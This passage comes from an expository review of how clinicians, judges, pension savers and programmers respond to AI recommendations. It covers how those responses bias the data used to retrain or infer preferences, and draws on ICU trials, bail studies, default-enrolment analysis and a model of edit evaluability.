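In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat patients from real hospital records. An AI recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

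Clinicians who saw the advice made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time. Those who didn't see it did so 33% of the time, so most of the apparent acceptances would probably have happened anyway.

Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the AI in every decision. Three considered each recommendation and either accepted all of it, usually when they were unsure, or overruled it. Two relied on at least part of the advice every time. The other twelve negotiated, for example by giving the recommended fluids without the vasopressor, changing a dose, or waiting an hour or two before starting a drug. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, these twelve agreed with the advice on one treatment but not the other.

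Singh and colleagues consider such modifications the most informative kind of response. A modified plan shows that the recommendation was roughly right, and in which direction it was wrong. The 2023 study also suggests caution about judging skill by rank. Both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians, the most senior grade, while two of the seven who ignored it were less senior. However, a sample of 24 is too small to be conclusive.

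Researchers can more easily test whether refusals depend on the quality of the advice when they write the advice themselves. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones with extreme doses, and said whether they would stop each one if it were about to take effect automatically.

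The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Since a third of all recommendations were unsafe, one that they stopped had a 59% chance of being unsafe, and one that they let through had an 11% chance. Acceptance was stronger evidence than refusal, the reverse of the calendar example, because these physicians were fairly ready to refuse.

Physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, while more experienced physicians did so in 28%. This looks much like B's referral. But physicians also asked more often after an unsafe recommendation (57% of cases) than after a safe one (36%), so a system that treated every referral as a sign of low skill would ignore some well-founded doubts.

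A larger experiment tested whether clinicians' changes to the advice improved it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave difficult cases to 228 US critical care physicians. A panel of five experts had already rated the 14 to 16 possible plans for each patient. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen one 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians without advice chose one 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different statistically from 56.3%.

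When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a plan one step away, such as the same fluids with a different level of vasopressors. These plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. So the advice could improve a decision even when the physician did not follow it. The researchers argue that future studies should stop sorting decisions into "followed" and "not followed".

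Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and this effect did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When a physician modifies a recommended plan, the change may therefore move the plan toward what they would have chosen alone without fully reaching it.

In live care, managers can change clinicians' responses without changing the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked the clinicians' notes. When it found a serious problem, it showed a red alert that clinicians had to acknowledge but could leave unresolved. Penda tracked how often visits ended with a red alert still in place. A high rate could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts,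 had not read them, or had decided not to follow them.

In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower than among colleagues for whom the software ran without showing alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good. The rate fell substantially after Penda began coaching clinicians, praising those who used the tool well, and telling each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'.

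Part of the problem had been that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the alert came too late. Others may have started accepting advice they doubted because their managers were watching and they feared blame. A system that learned only from the falling rate would infer that clinicians had come to like its advice more.

In this case, the higher compliance probably helped patients. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had it. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

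### When advice shapes the next training data

Clinicians who follow a model also change the medical records on which developers train its successor. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) drew early attention to this feedback, and the sepsis experiment shows that it could be large. Physicians with advice chose the recommended treatment more than three times as often as physicians without it, and some of the recommendations were poor. A new model trained on the choices of physicians with advice would therefore overestimate how often physicians choose those treatments on their own.

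Training on patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' choices does not solve the problem, because the advice affects outcomes too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that predicts survival on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO and die. Developers retrain the model on these deaths, and its estimate falls to 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the records will not show it, because none of them receive it.

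A successful warning can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of dangerously low blood pressure, and clinicians respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 30 patients then develop the problem, so the model's estimate seems too high. If developers retrain the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will rate similar patients at 30%. Clinicians may then stop treating them, and the number of cases per 100 will rise to 60. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating on such data can remove the signals that made a tool useful.

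Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a study in which retraining made performance worse. It also explains that a model that helps prevent sepsis will prevent some deaths, which distorts the data for a later model that predicts death.

The outcome check that Singh and colleagues rely on can mislead. If clinicians refer their sickest heart patients to cardiologists, those patients may do worse than the rest, making referral look harmful even if it helped them. Singh and colleagues say that developers need statistical methods for separating the effect of a treatment from the reasons for choosing it, but they do not develop these methods. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen to a patient under each treatment. Such models work best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they depend on the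 assumption that no unrecorded difference between patients influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Another remedy is to keep some patients' care free of the model's influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data on ordinary care without it. Penda's silent mode produced such data, since the software recorded the alerts it would have shown while clinicians worked without them. But if the model is useful, patients treated without it receive worse care. And because medical practice keeps changing, hospitals would have to keep treating some patients this way for as long as they update the model.

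## Judges, pension savers and the pull of the recommended option

Physicians in the sepsis experiment moved towards the recommended treatment about as strongly when it was poor as when it was good. Some may have trusted the software too much. But a doctor whose patient dies also has more to explain if she rejected the advice than if she followed it. That can lead her to choose the recommended option even when she thinks it is wrong, and a system that learns from her choice will record a preference she doesn't have.

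*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this pull mathematically. Its main example is a judge who must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial or release him, after software has recommended one or the other. The judge has seen the defendant answer questions in court, while the software draws on records of many past defendants, so a good decision uses both sources of information.

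### A judge who pays extra for some mistakes

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble has a cost c_I. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses his court date has a cost c_II. If p is her estimate of the chance that a release turns out badly, releasing costs p × c_II on average and detaining costs (1 − p) × c_I. Detaining is the cheaper choice when

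p > c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Suppose a wrongful detention costs 1 and a wrongful release costs 2. She then detains anyone whose risk she puts above 1/3.

A recommendation to detain affects her in two ways. It is evidence, because the software may know something she does not, so she raises p. That improves her decisions. But if she releases the defendant against the advice and he commits a crime, she also bears an extra personal cost, Δ (delta). Her threshold becomes

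c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ)

When Δ is 3, the threshold falls to 1/6. Suppose the judge puts the risk at 25% after hearing the advice. Under the original losses, she should release the defendant, because the expected loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 from releasing him and 0.75 from detaining him. But she also counts Δ, which raises her expected loss from releasing him to 0.25 × (2 + 3) = 1.25, so she detains him.

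A program that inferred the judge's priorities from her decisions would work backwards from her threshold. Someone who is undecided at a risk of 1/6 treats one wrongful release as equal to five wrongful detentions. A program that ignored the extra loss would therefore estimate that wrongful release matters five times as much to her as wrongful detention, when the true figure is two. If developers then set the software to recommend detention above 1/6, it would recommend detention for more defendants, and the judge would apply her stricter threshold to all of them.

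McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two reasons why a mistake may weigh more on a judge who went against the recommendation. One is institutional, since auditors or journalists may criticise a judge more harshly for a bad outcome if the judge had ignored a warning. Detaining someone needlessly rarely comes to light, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released, so a recommendation to detain probably influences judges more than a recommendation to release.

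The other source is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If the judge treats the recommended option as her reference point, any result worse than the one it would have produced feels like a loss. When losses count λ (lambda) times as much as gains, a mistake made against the advice gets extra weight equal to λ − 1 times its ordinary weight. A λ of 2.5 gives the extra 3 for a wrongful release, and adds 1.5 for a wrongful detention when the software recommended release.

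| Software recommends | Cost to her of a wrongful detention | Cost to her of a wrongful release | She detains above | Ratio a program would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Detention | 1 | 5 | 17% | 5 |
| Release | 2.5 | 2 | 56% | 0.8 |

A defendant whose risk she puts anywhere between 17% and 56% gets whichever decision the software recommended.

The extra penalty might instead apply to every departure from the advice, mistaken or not, perhaps because the judge has to fill in a form. A flat penalty of 0.5 also lowers the threshold to 1/6, so we cannot tell from her ordinary decisions which kind she faces. But when a defendant is almost certainly harmless in her view, a judge who fears only mistakes will release him, while one who faces a flat penalty of 1 or more will still follow the advice to detain him.

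The pull can do little harm to decisions while badly distorting what a program learns from them. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the software each receive a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a release ends badly if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The software recommends detention whenever its own number is above one half. With the penalties for errors used here, a judge working alone has an average loss of 0.333 per defendant. The recommendation cuts this to 0.167 if she feels no pull and to 0.177 if Δ is 3. She therefore keeps 94% of the benefit of the advice, but her decisions after a recommendation to detain overstate her concern about wrongful release by a factor of 2.5. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that advice can be worse than no advice, for example when the pull is strong and the software has much less information than the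 judge.

### Do recommendations change how judges weigh risk?

This is hard to test in real courts because software usually gives judges a prediction and a recommendation together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky. Judges there could already hear whether software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law began recommending that all defendants at low or moderate risk be released without money bail, a deposit that a defendant must pay to leave jail. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. If a recommendation matters only as information, the law should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level.

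Albright studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Before the law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, judges released 31% of them that way. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

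A second comparison used the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant who scored 13 on the risk scale got the recommendation and one who scored 14 did not, although their risk was almost the same. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off, partly because they heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large, since judges were lenient in only 16% of cases just above the cut-off.

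The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so the prediction may have caused some of the change. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without software.

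Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted part of the blame from the judge to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. In the example above, halving the weight on a wrongful release from 2 to 1 would raise the judge's threshold from 1/3 to 1/2. The study is strong evidence that a recommendation influences judges in some way beyond giving them information. It is weaker evidence that blame is the reason, because a new law may also persuade judges that they ought to release more people.

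Elections provide a more direct test of whether judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct by defendants barely changed. A visible mistake does a judge more harm when an election is near, although the software is no more accurate then.

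People with no career at stake also respond to risk predictions, so fear of blame is probably not the whole explanation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. Green and Chen measured separately how a risk prediction changed participants' estimates of risk and how it changed their decisions at a given estimate, two effects that other studies had mixed together.

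The predictions made participants' estimates more accurate, but they also changed the decisions participants made from those estimates. In the pretrial cases, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The predictions came with no instruction to detain a defendant or refuse a loan, so drawing attention to risk may be enough to make people give it more weight. Green and Chen acknowledge that experts making real decisions may behave differently.

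The pull of a recommendation can also be modest. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw software's recommendations in a random selection of bail hearings. The judge went against the software in about 30% of hearings when its recommendation was hidden. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

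Most of that shift was towards harsher decisions. When the software recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of hearings without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When it recommended release without cash bail, agreement rose from 85% to 89%. This fits the idea that ignoring a warning is the more dangerous mistake for a judge. But the judge also disagreed more often with the harsh recommendations to begin with, and they provided new information as well as pressure to follow them.

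A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that some judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the recommendations of risk tools much more closely than others. A response model with a single Δ for all judges would therefore be wrong about many of them. The brief also concluded that reforms built around these tools had little or no effect on incarceration. Albright's results don't necessarily contradict that second finding, because she measured the first bail decision, and defendants given money bail still go free if they can pay it.

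### Withholding some recommendations

If designers know that one recommendation distorts decisions, they can use it less often. In the example with two numbers, the best software would recommend detention in 50% of cases for a judge who felt no pull, but in 47% for a judge with a Δ of 3.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider adding a third message, "don't know", for cases in which the software's prediction is uncertain. If the software uses the three messages equally often, the judge's average loss falls from 0.177 to 0.116. Most of this gain comes from the extra information that three messages carry, since a judge who felt no pull would improve almost as much, from 0.167 to 0.111. The rest comes from freeing the judge who does feel the pull to use her own judgement in the middle cases.

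Many judges and doctors see a full risk score instead of a simple recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding borderline scores can help people who feel pulled towards the recommended option. A score just above the threshold gives little reason to prefer either detention or release, but a judge may read it as a recommendation to detain. For someone who feels no such pull, hiding a score can only do harm, because it removes information.

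The remedy depends on how the judge interprets the absence of a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess assume she correctly takes it to mean a middling risk, but a nervous judge might take it as a warning. They also assume that she and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is, apart from the recommendation's pull. If she instead cared equally about both mistakes, she would detain only when the risk was above 1/2. An extra penalty of 1 would then lower her threshold to 1/3, which is what the designer wants, so removing the pull would make her decisions worse.

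Withholding recommendations also produces better data. When the software gives no recommendation, the judge's threshold should return to about 1/3, which reveals the true ratio of two. A program would still have to estimate how risky she thought each defendant was, because court records don't contain that.

### Comparing choices under opposite proposals

We can learn something about people's preferences without knowing what causes the pull of a recommended option or how strong it is. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, compare the choices people make under opposite defaults. A *default* is the option that takes effect, or feels expected, if a person does nothing to depart from it. It is one kind of *frame*, a feature of how a choice looks to the person that doesn't change the options themselves.

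Suppose an assistant books business trips between two cities. It proposes the train to a random half of the travellers and the flight to the rest, and each traveller can accept or switch. Travellers take the train 80% of the time when the assistant proposes the train and 30% of the time when it proposes the flight.

The most informative people are those who reject the proposal. If someone takes the train despite a proposal to fly, she would presumably take it if the assistant proposed it too. So 30% of travellers choose the train either way. Similarly, the 20% who reject the train would choose the flight either way. That leaves 50% who take whatever the assistant proposes. Half of the travellers therefore choose consistently, and 30 out of every 50 of those, or 60%, prefer the train. In general,

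share of consistent choosers who prefer the train = a / (a + 1 − b)

where a is the share who take the train when the assistant proposes the flight (0.3), and b is the share who take it when the assistant proposes the train (0.8).

The other half of the travellers have not revealed a preference. The share of all travellers who prefer the train therefore lies between 30%, if only those who chose it consistently prefer it, and 80%, if the other half all prefer it too.

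Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to reach these results.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| What a traveller prefers does not depend on the proposal | She takes a proposal to fly as a hint that the trains are running late, or the proposal changes what she wants |
| The proposal a traveller sees is unrelated to her preferences | The assistant proposes trains to people who have taken trains before |
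| Someone who chooses the same option under both proposals prefers it | She always forgets how long it takes to get to the airport |
| Nobody acts against a proposal out of contrariness | Some people dislike pressure and switch to whatever the assistant did not propose |

The second assumption is a particular problem for systems that learn. If the assistant guessed every traveller's preference perfectly, everyone would accept its proposals. An analyst who believed the proposals were random would conclude that no traveller has a consistent preference and that they all do what the assistant suggests.

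Contrary people, who always reject the proposal, make the answer less precise. Suppose 10 of every 100 travellers are contrary. They are among the 30 who take the train when the assistant proposes the flight, and among the 20 who reject the train when the assistant proposes it. That leaves 30 consistent choosers, of whom 20 prefer the train, which is 67% rather than 60%. If nobody knows how many contrary people there are, the data show only that at least 60% of consistent choosers prefer the train. For all travellers, the possible range widens to between 10% and 100%.

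### What pension savers prefer

Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American health care and insurance company that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Employees hired before the change had to sign up for the plan, while those hired afterwards were enrolled unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under the first rule and 85.9% under the second.

By the same arithmetic, 49.1% would enrol under either rule and 14.1% would stay out under either. These two groups make up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them prefer to enrol. Among all employees, the share who prefer to enrol lies between 49.1% and 85.9%. Allowing for contrary employees would widen that range to between 35% and 100%.

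The company did not assign the two rules at random, but employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. Employees might also have taken automatic enrolment as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck think this unlikely, because if employees had treated the new default rate as advice, those not subject to automatic enrolment would probably have moved their savings to that rate, and they did not.

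The third assumption is harder to defend. Someone who gives too much weight to money today may refuse to enrol under both rules and regret it at 65, but the method would count her as truly preferring not to save. Some evidence suggests that this bias does not explain refusals across the company as a whole. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only after two years, and enrolment was least popular in the groups most likely to leave before then, for whom staying out could be sensible.

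To estimate a single figure instead of a range, the analyst has to make an assumption about what people who follow the default prefer. In the pension data, these people probably have different preferences from everyone else, so the simplest assumption, that 77.7% of them would prefer to enrol too, is doubtful. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 40 points more likely to prefer enrolment.

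When Goldin and Reck adjusted for pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 71% of the employees who followed the default preferred to enrol. Another of their models, which assumes that people depart from the default only when they care enough about the outcome to make the effort, gives 56%. The estimates for the whole workforce are closer together, at 75% and 69%, because both models give the same result for the majority of employees, whose choice did not depend on the default.

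The travel example has fewer consistent choosers, so this assumption matters more. If only 20% of the swayed travellers prefer the train, then 40% of all travellers do, and an assistant that generalised from the consistent choosers would wrongly conclude that the train is more popular.

To learn what swayed people prefer, Goldin and Reck suggest making some of them less easily swayed. This means changing something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they want, such as time pressure or the effort of opting out. Suppose the assistant shows some travellers a clear comparison of prices and journey times, and 70% of them take the train when it is proposed and 35% when the flight is proposed, instead of 80% and 30%. Now 65% choose consistently, up from 50%. For every 15 travellers added to the consistent group, 5 prefer the train and 10 prefer to fly, so they favour the train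 less than the rest of that group does. The possible share of all travellers who prefer the train also narrows, to between 35% and 70%. This works only if the comparison helps people choose without changing their preferences, and it doesn't show what those who still follow the proposal prefer.

### When one person's choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a cautious rule for judging which option is better for a person. Roughly, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose an assistant proposes a train to a traveller on some occasions and a flight on others, with both always available. If she takes the train every time, the rule ranks the train as better for her. If she takes whichever one the assistant proposes, the rule ranks neither above the other.

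The rule never overrules a person's choice, and Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule with this property can rank more pairs of options. Under weak assumptions, its rankings never run in a circle, so there is always at least one option that no other beats. But each new frame in which someone chooses differently can remove a ranking and cannot restore one. A person whose choices depend on many small details may end up with almost no rankings.

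Goldin and Reck object that the rule gives no answer for people whose choices depend on the frame, although they are the ones affected when a designer changes the frame. The rule is also difficult to apply when each person appears in the data only once, as in the pension records, because nobody can tell who is consistent. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule leaves some pairs unranked, and suggest refining it. An analyst might, for example, ignore choices that a traveller made without reading the message. But the analyst needs some way to recognise which choices deserve less weight. Goldin and Reck point out that there is often little reason to believe that everyone chooses well under any of the defaults in the data.

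Consistent choices can also be mistakes. The worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares because she thinks they are safe may do so under every default, and the rule would then rank that choice as best for her. In a later paper, Bernheim defends defining welfare by choice instead of by well-being or underlying goals. He argues that inferring well-being from choices, or measuring it directly, raises serious conceptual difficulties.

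The disagreement is partly about whether a swayed person has a preference at all. Goldin and Reck define a preference by how well each option serves a person's objectives, so a swayed traveller may have one that her choices hide. But they note that someone who thinks swayed people have no preference that matters for welfare can stop at the figure for consistent choosers. In the travel example, that figure would be 60% for the train, and the swayed half of travellers would have no such preference to discover.

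### Why a system should sometimes vary its proposals

An assistant that always proposes what it thinks is best will never see how travellers respond to the other option. If it starts out believing that travellers prefer the train, it will propose the train every time, and 80% will accept. If it starts out believing that they prefer the flight, it will propose the flight every time, and 70% will accept. Either result would seem to confirm the assistant's initial belief, even though both could come from the same travellers.

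Choosing some proposals at random would expose the problem. Even 50 random proposals of each kind would be enough to show that proposals have a strong effect, with margins of error of about 11 and 13 percentage points for the two shares in the example. With 1,000 of each, the margins would be below 3 points. If a traveller makes the same journey every month, the assistant could also vary its proposals from trip to trip and see whether her choices are consistent. But Goldin and Reck caution that the order in which people see the two frames may affect their choices.

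Random proposals can leave people who follow them with the option they like less. In the travel example, 50 out of every 100 travellers take whatever the assistant proposes, and about 25 of those would end up with the option they like less. Always proposing the train could be better or worse than this, since it fails every swayed traveller who would rather fly, and there could be anywhere from none to 50 of them.

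An employer could reasonably ask business travellers to agree to such a test because the harm is small, but a random recommendation to jail someone would be indefensible. The Dane County trial avoided this by randomly hiding genuine recommendations from the judge. Every defendant still received a judge's decision, and researchers could compare the decisions made with and without the advice.

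## Editing assistants: refusing a good proposal because it is hard to check

The judges and travellers in the last section tended to accept whatever the software recommended, but people using editing software may tend to reject its proposals. Suppose a coding assistant proposes reorganising twelve files. The change would improve the program, but the programmer would need an afternoon to check that nothing breaks, so she rejects it. A system that assumes she rejected the change because she disliked it will infer that she likes the code as it is.

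Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*. They focus on *evaluability*, which is how easily a person can judge whether a proposal is good. In their model, an assistant proposes a new version of some code, text or design, which replaces the current version only if the user accepts it. They tested the idea only on simulated users.

### A response rule with a penalty for distance

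The model starts from a user who has a habitual response to each kind of proposal and departs from it only when the benefit justifies the mental effort. She chooses her probabilities of accepting and refusing to maximise

average value − (1/β) × departure from habit

The departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If v is the value of the proposed version minus the value of the current one, the solution is

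odds of accepting = habitual odds × e^(βv)

With even habitual odds, this is the ordinary logistic rule, and β again measures how closely choices follow value. Zhu and colleagues instead assume that the habitual odds of accepting fall as the proposal gets further from the current version. The full rule is then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − ρg(t))))

Here t is the distance, g(t) is a function that increases with distance, and ρ (rho) measures how hard this user finds it to check changes. Her response depends on the value she would gain minus a penalty for distance. This penalty is similar to the extra term that could explain why some clinicians decline treatments they cannot carry out.

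The *acceptance frontier* is the set of proposals for which the gain equals the penalty. She will probably accept a proposal if the gain exceeds the penalty, and probably refuse it if the gain is smaller.

In the paper's illustration, an edit at distance t is worth t to the user, the penalty is 0.5t², and β is 1. The average gain in the table is the edit's value times the chance that she accepts it.

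| Distance and value of edit | Penalty | Chance she accepts | Average gain | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

At distance 3 she refuses 82% of the time, although the edit is worth more to her than either of the smaller ones.

### Why a likely refusal can be the most informative response

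The last column is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much one response can reveal about a small difference in ρ. For this rule it is

β² × g(t)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that she accepts. The factor g(t)² grows with distance because ρ matters more for larger edits. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when acceptance and refusal are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero when the response is a foregone conclusion. Almost everyone can check a tiny edit and almost everyone refuses an enormous one, so neither response is much use for telling users apart.

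The peak lies somewhere between, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is always beyond the acceptance frontier, where refusal is more likely than acceptance. At the frontier, p(1 − p) is at its maximum, so a small step further out barely changes it. But g(t)² is still rising, so the step increases the information. They call this result the *information frontier*. The proof requires that the penalty eventually outgrows the value of the edit. In the illustration, the peak is just past distance 3, where a response carries about three times as much information as at distance 2 and about 50 times as much as at distance 1.

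Suppose a second programmer values the same edits as much as the first does but finds them easier to check, with ρ at 0.3 instead of 0.5. At distance 1 they accept at similar rates, 67% for her and 62% for the first programmer. At distance 3 she accepts 57% of the time and the first programmer only 18%. If an assistant starts out thinking that its user is equally likely to be either of them, one refusal at distance 3 raises the probability that the user is the first programmer to 66%, and one acceptance lowers it to 24%. At distance 1, the same responses would move it only to 53% or 48%.

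An assistant that tries to maximise acceptance will propose edits at distance 1 to the first programmer. These gain her 0.62 on average, while edits at distance 2 would gain her 1. The assistant will also learn almost nothing about how well its user can check edits, so if she is the second programmer, it may never discover that edits at distance 3 would gain her 1.72 on average.

Proposing distance 3 to the first programmer lowers her average gain from 1 to 0.55, so the test makes sense only if enough proposals follow for the assistant to use what it has learned. Zhu and colleagues measure success only by the value of the final version, which leaves out the time a user spends checking edits that she then refuses. If they included that time, fewer of these tests would be worthwhile.

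The information frontier also assumes the value of the edit is known. If the assistant is unsure of that value too, a refusal at distance 3 could come from the first programmer or from someone who checks easily (ρ = 0.3) but values the edit at only 1.2. Both accept 18% of proposals at that distance. The assistant can distinguish the two explanations by making proposals at several distances, but only if the designer knows roughly how value and penalty grow with distance. The same problem arises in the off-switch game, where a refusal could reflect either the action or the person judging it.

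### Two simulated tasks

Zhu and colleagues built a planner, PROSE-PLAN, that uses these ideas. It keeps a probability for each combination of what the user might want, how hard she finds checking, and how closely her choices follow value. For every possible proposal, it calculates how an acceptance and a refusal would each change those probabilities, and which proposal would be best to make next in each case. It picks the proposal with the highest average value after two steps.

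In the first task, a design has two early stages that are the same for every user and then branches in four directions, each with four more stages. The user wants to reach the end of one direction, and the assistant has five proposals to find out which one it is and get her there. Each shared stage is worth 0.75 to her, each stage in her preferred direction adds 2, and each stage in a wrong direction subtracts 3. The assistant may propose any stage, near or far.

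The design at the end of the right direction is worth 9.5, but it is six steps from the start. The penalty is ρ times the square of the distance, so with ρ at 0.3 it is 10.8. A user shown exactly the design she wanted would therefore accept it only 21% of the time. She would accept a stage halfway along the right direction 67% of the time.

The second, smaller task has two finished designs, one worth 5 to the user and the other 4, and the assistant can make only two proposals. Users accept either finished design so readily (95% and 88% of the time) that their response hardly shows which they prefer. Each design also has a half-finished version, worth 1 if it leads to the preferred design and −3 if it leads to the other. Users accept the right one 62% of the time and the wrong one only 3%. Proposing a half-finished version is therefore a good test of what the user wants, even though users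 refuse about two thirds of such proposals.

The table shows how often each kind of assistant reached the user's preferred design, over 200 simulated runs.

| How the assistant chooses | Four directions | Two designs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.5% | 42.5% |
| Highest expected value, ignoring the difficulty of checking | 0% | not tested |
| The same, but within a fixed distance | 0% | not tested |
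| One step ahead, assuming a typical user | 20% | not tested |
| One step ahead, learning about this user | 21.5% | 55% |
| Two steps ahead, without anticipating what it will learn | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Two steps ahead, already knowing the user | 99% | 99.5% |

In the first task, the assistants that ignored the difficulty of checking never left the shared stages, because those stages had the highest expected value while the right direction was unknown. The one-step planners kept proposing the far end of a direction, and users almost always refused. PROSE-PLAN did better by proposing intermediate stages, but its advantage disappeared when checking was easier (ρ = 0.18) or when the shared stages were worth more.

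But the best realistic assistant in the first task was a simpler version of PROSE-PLAN that updated its estimates after each real response but ignored future learning when choosing a proposal. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in this task already reveal a lot about the user, so planning to learn is partly redundant. That would explain a tie, but the full version did 25 percentage points worse. The first task is therefore good evidence for looking ahead and allowing for the difficulty of checking, but not for choosing proposals in order to learn.

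The second task does support choosing proposals in order to learn. PROSE-PLAN tested a half-finished design first in every run and reached the preferred design far more often than the simpler version did. However, the average value of the final design to users rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong design was almost as good as the right one. The tests also showed which design the user wanted rather than how hard she found checking, so they did not directly test the information frontier.

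In both tasks, the simulated users followed the response rule that PROSE-PLAN assumed, so the results show what an assistant could gain if people behaved this way, not whether they do. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer the status quo more strongly when a proposed change is larger, but they did not measure the penalty in any real editing tool.

### What people do with suggestions they have accepted

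In the model, the user checks a proposal before responding. But developers often accept a suggestion and leave checking it for later, as De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) note in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. The easiest way to check code is to put it in the program and run it, so an acceptance may mean only that the code looked worth trying.

Records of what developers do next fit this description. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studied a Google tool that changes code on request and lets the developer accept or discard the result. After accepting, developers' next action in the same part of the code was most often to delete something (33%) or type (29%). In another 12% of cases, they made a new request to the tool, though some had probably moved on to another task. Many developers who refused an edit still wanted help with the code,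 since the next action after a refusal was a new request in 24% of cases.

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked AI suggestions that 1,141 developers had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. Most suggestions were either left almost intact or removed completely. Even when developers first adapted a suggestion to their needs, their next edit removed it 23% of the time. The researchers selected files that seemed to contain later edits, so the rates may differ for accepted code in general.

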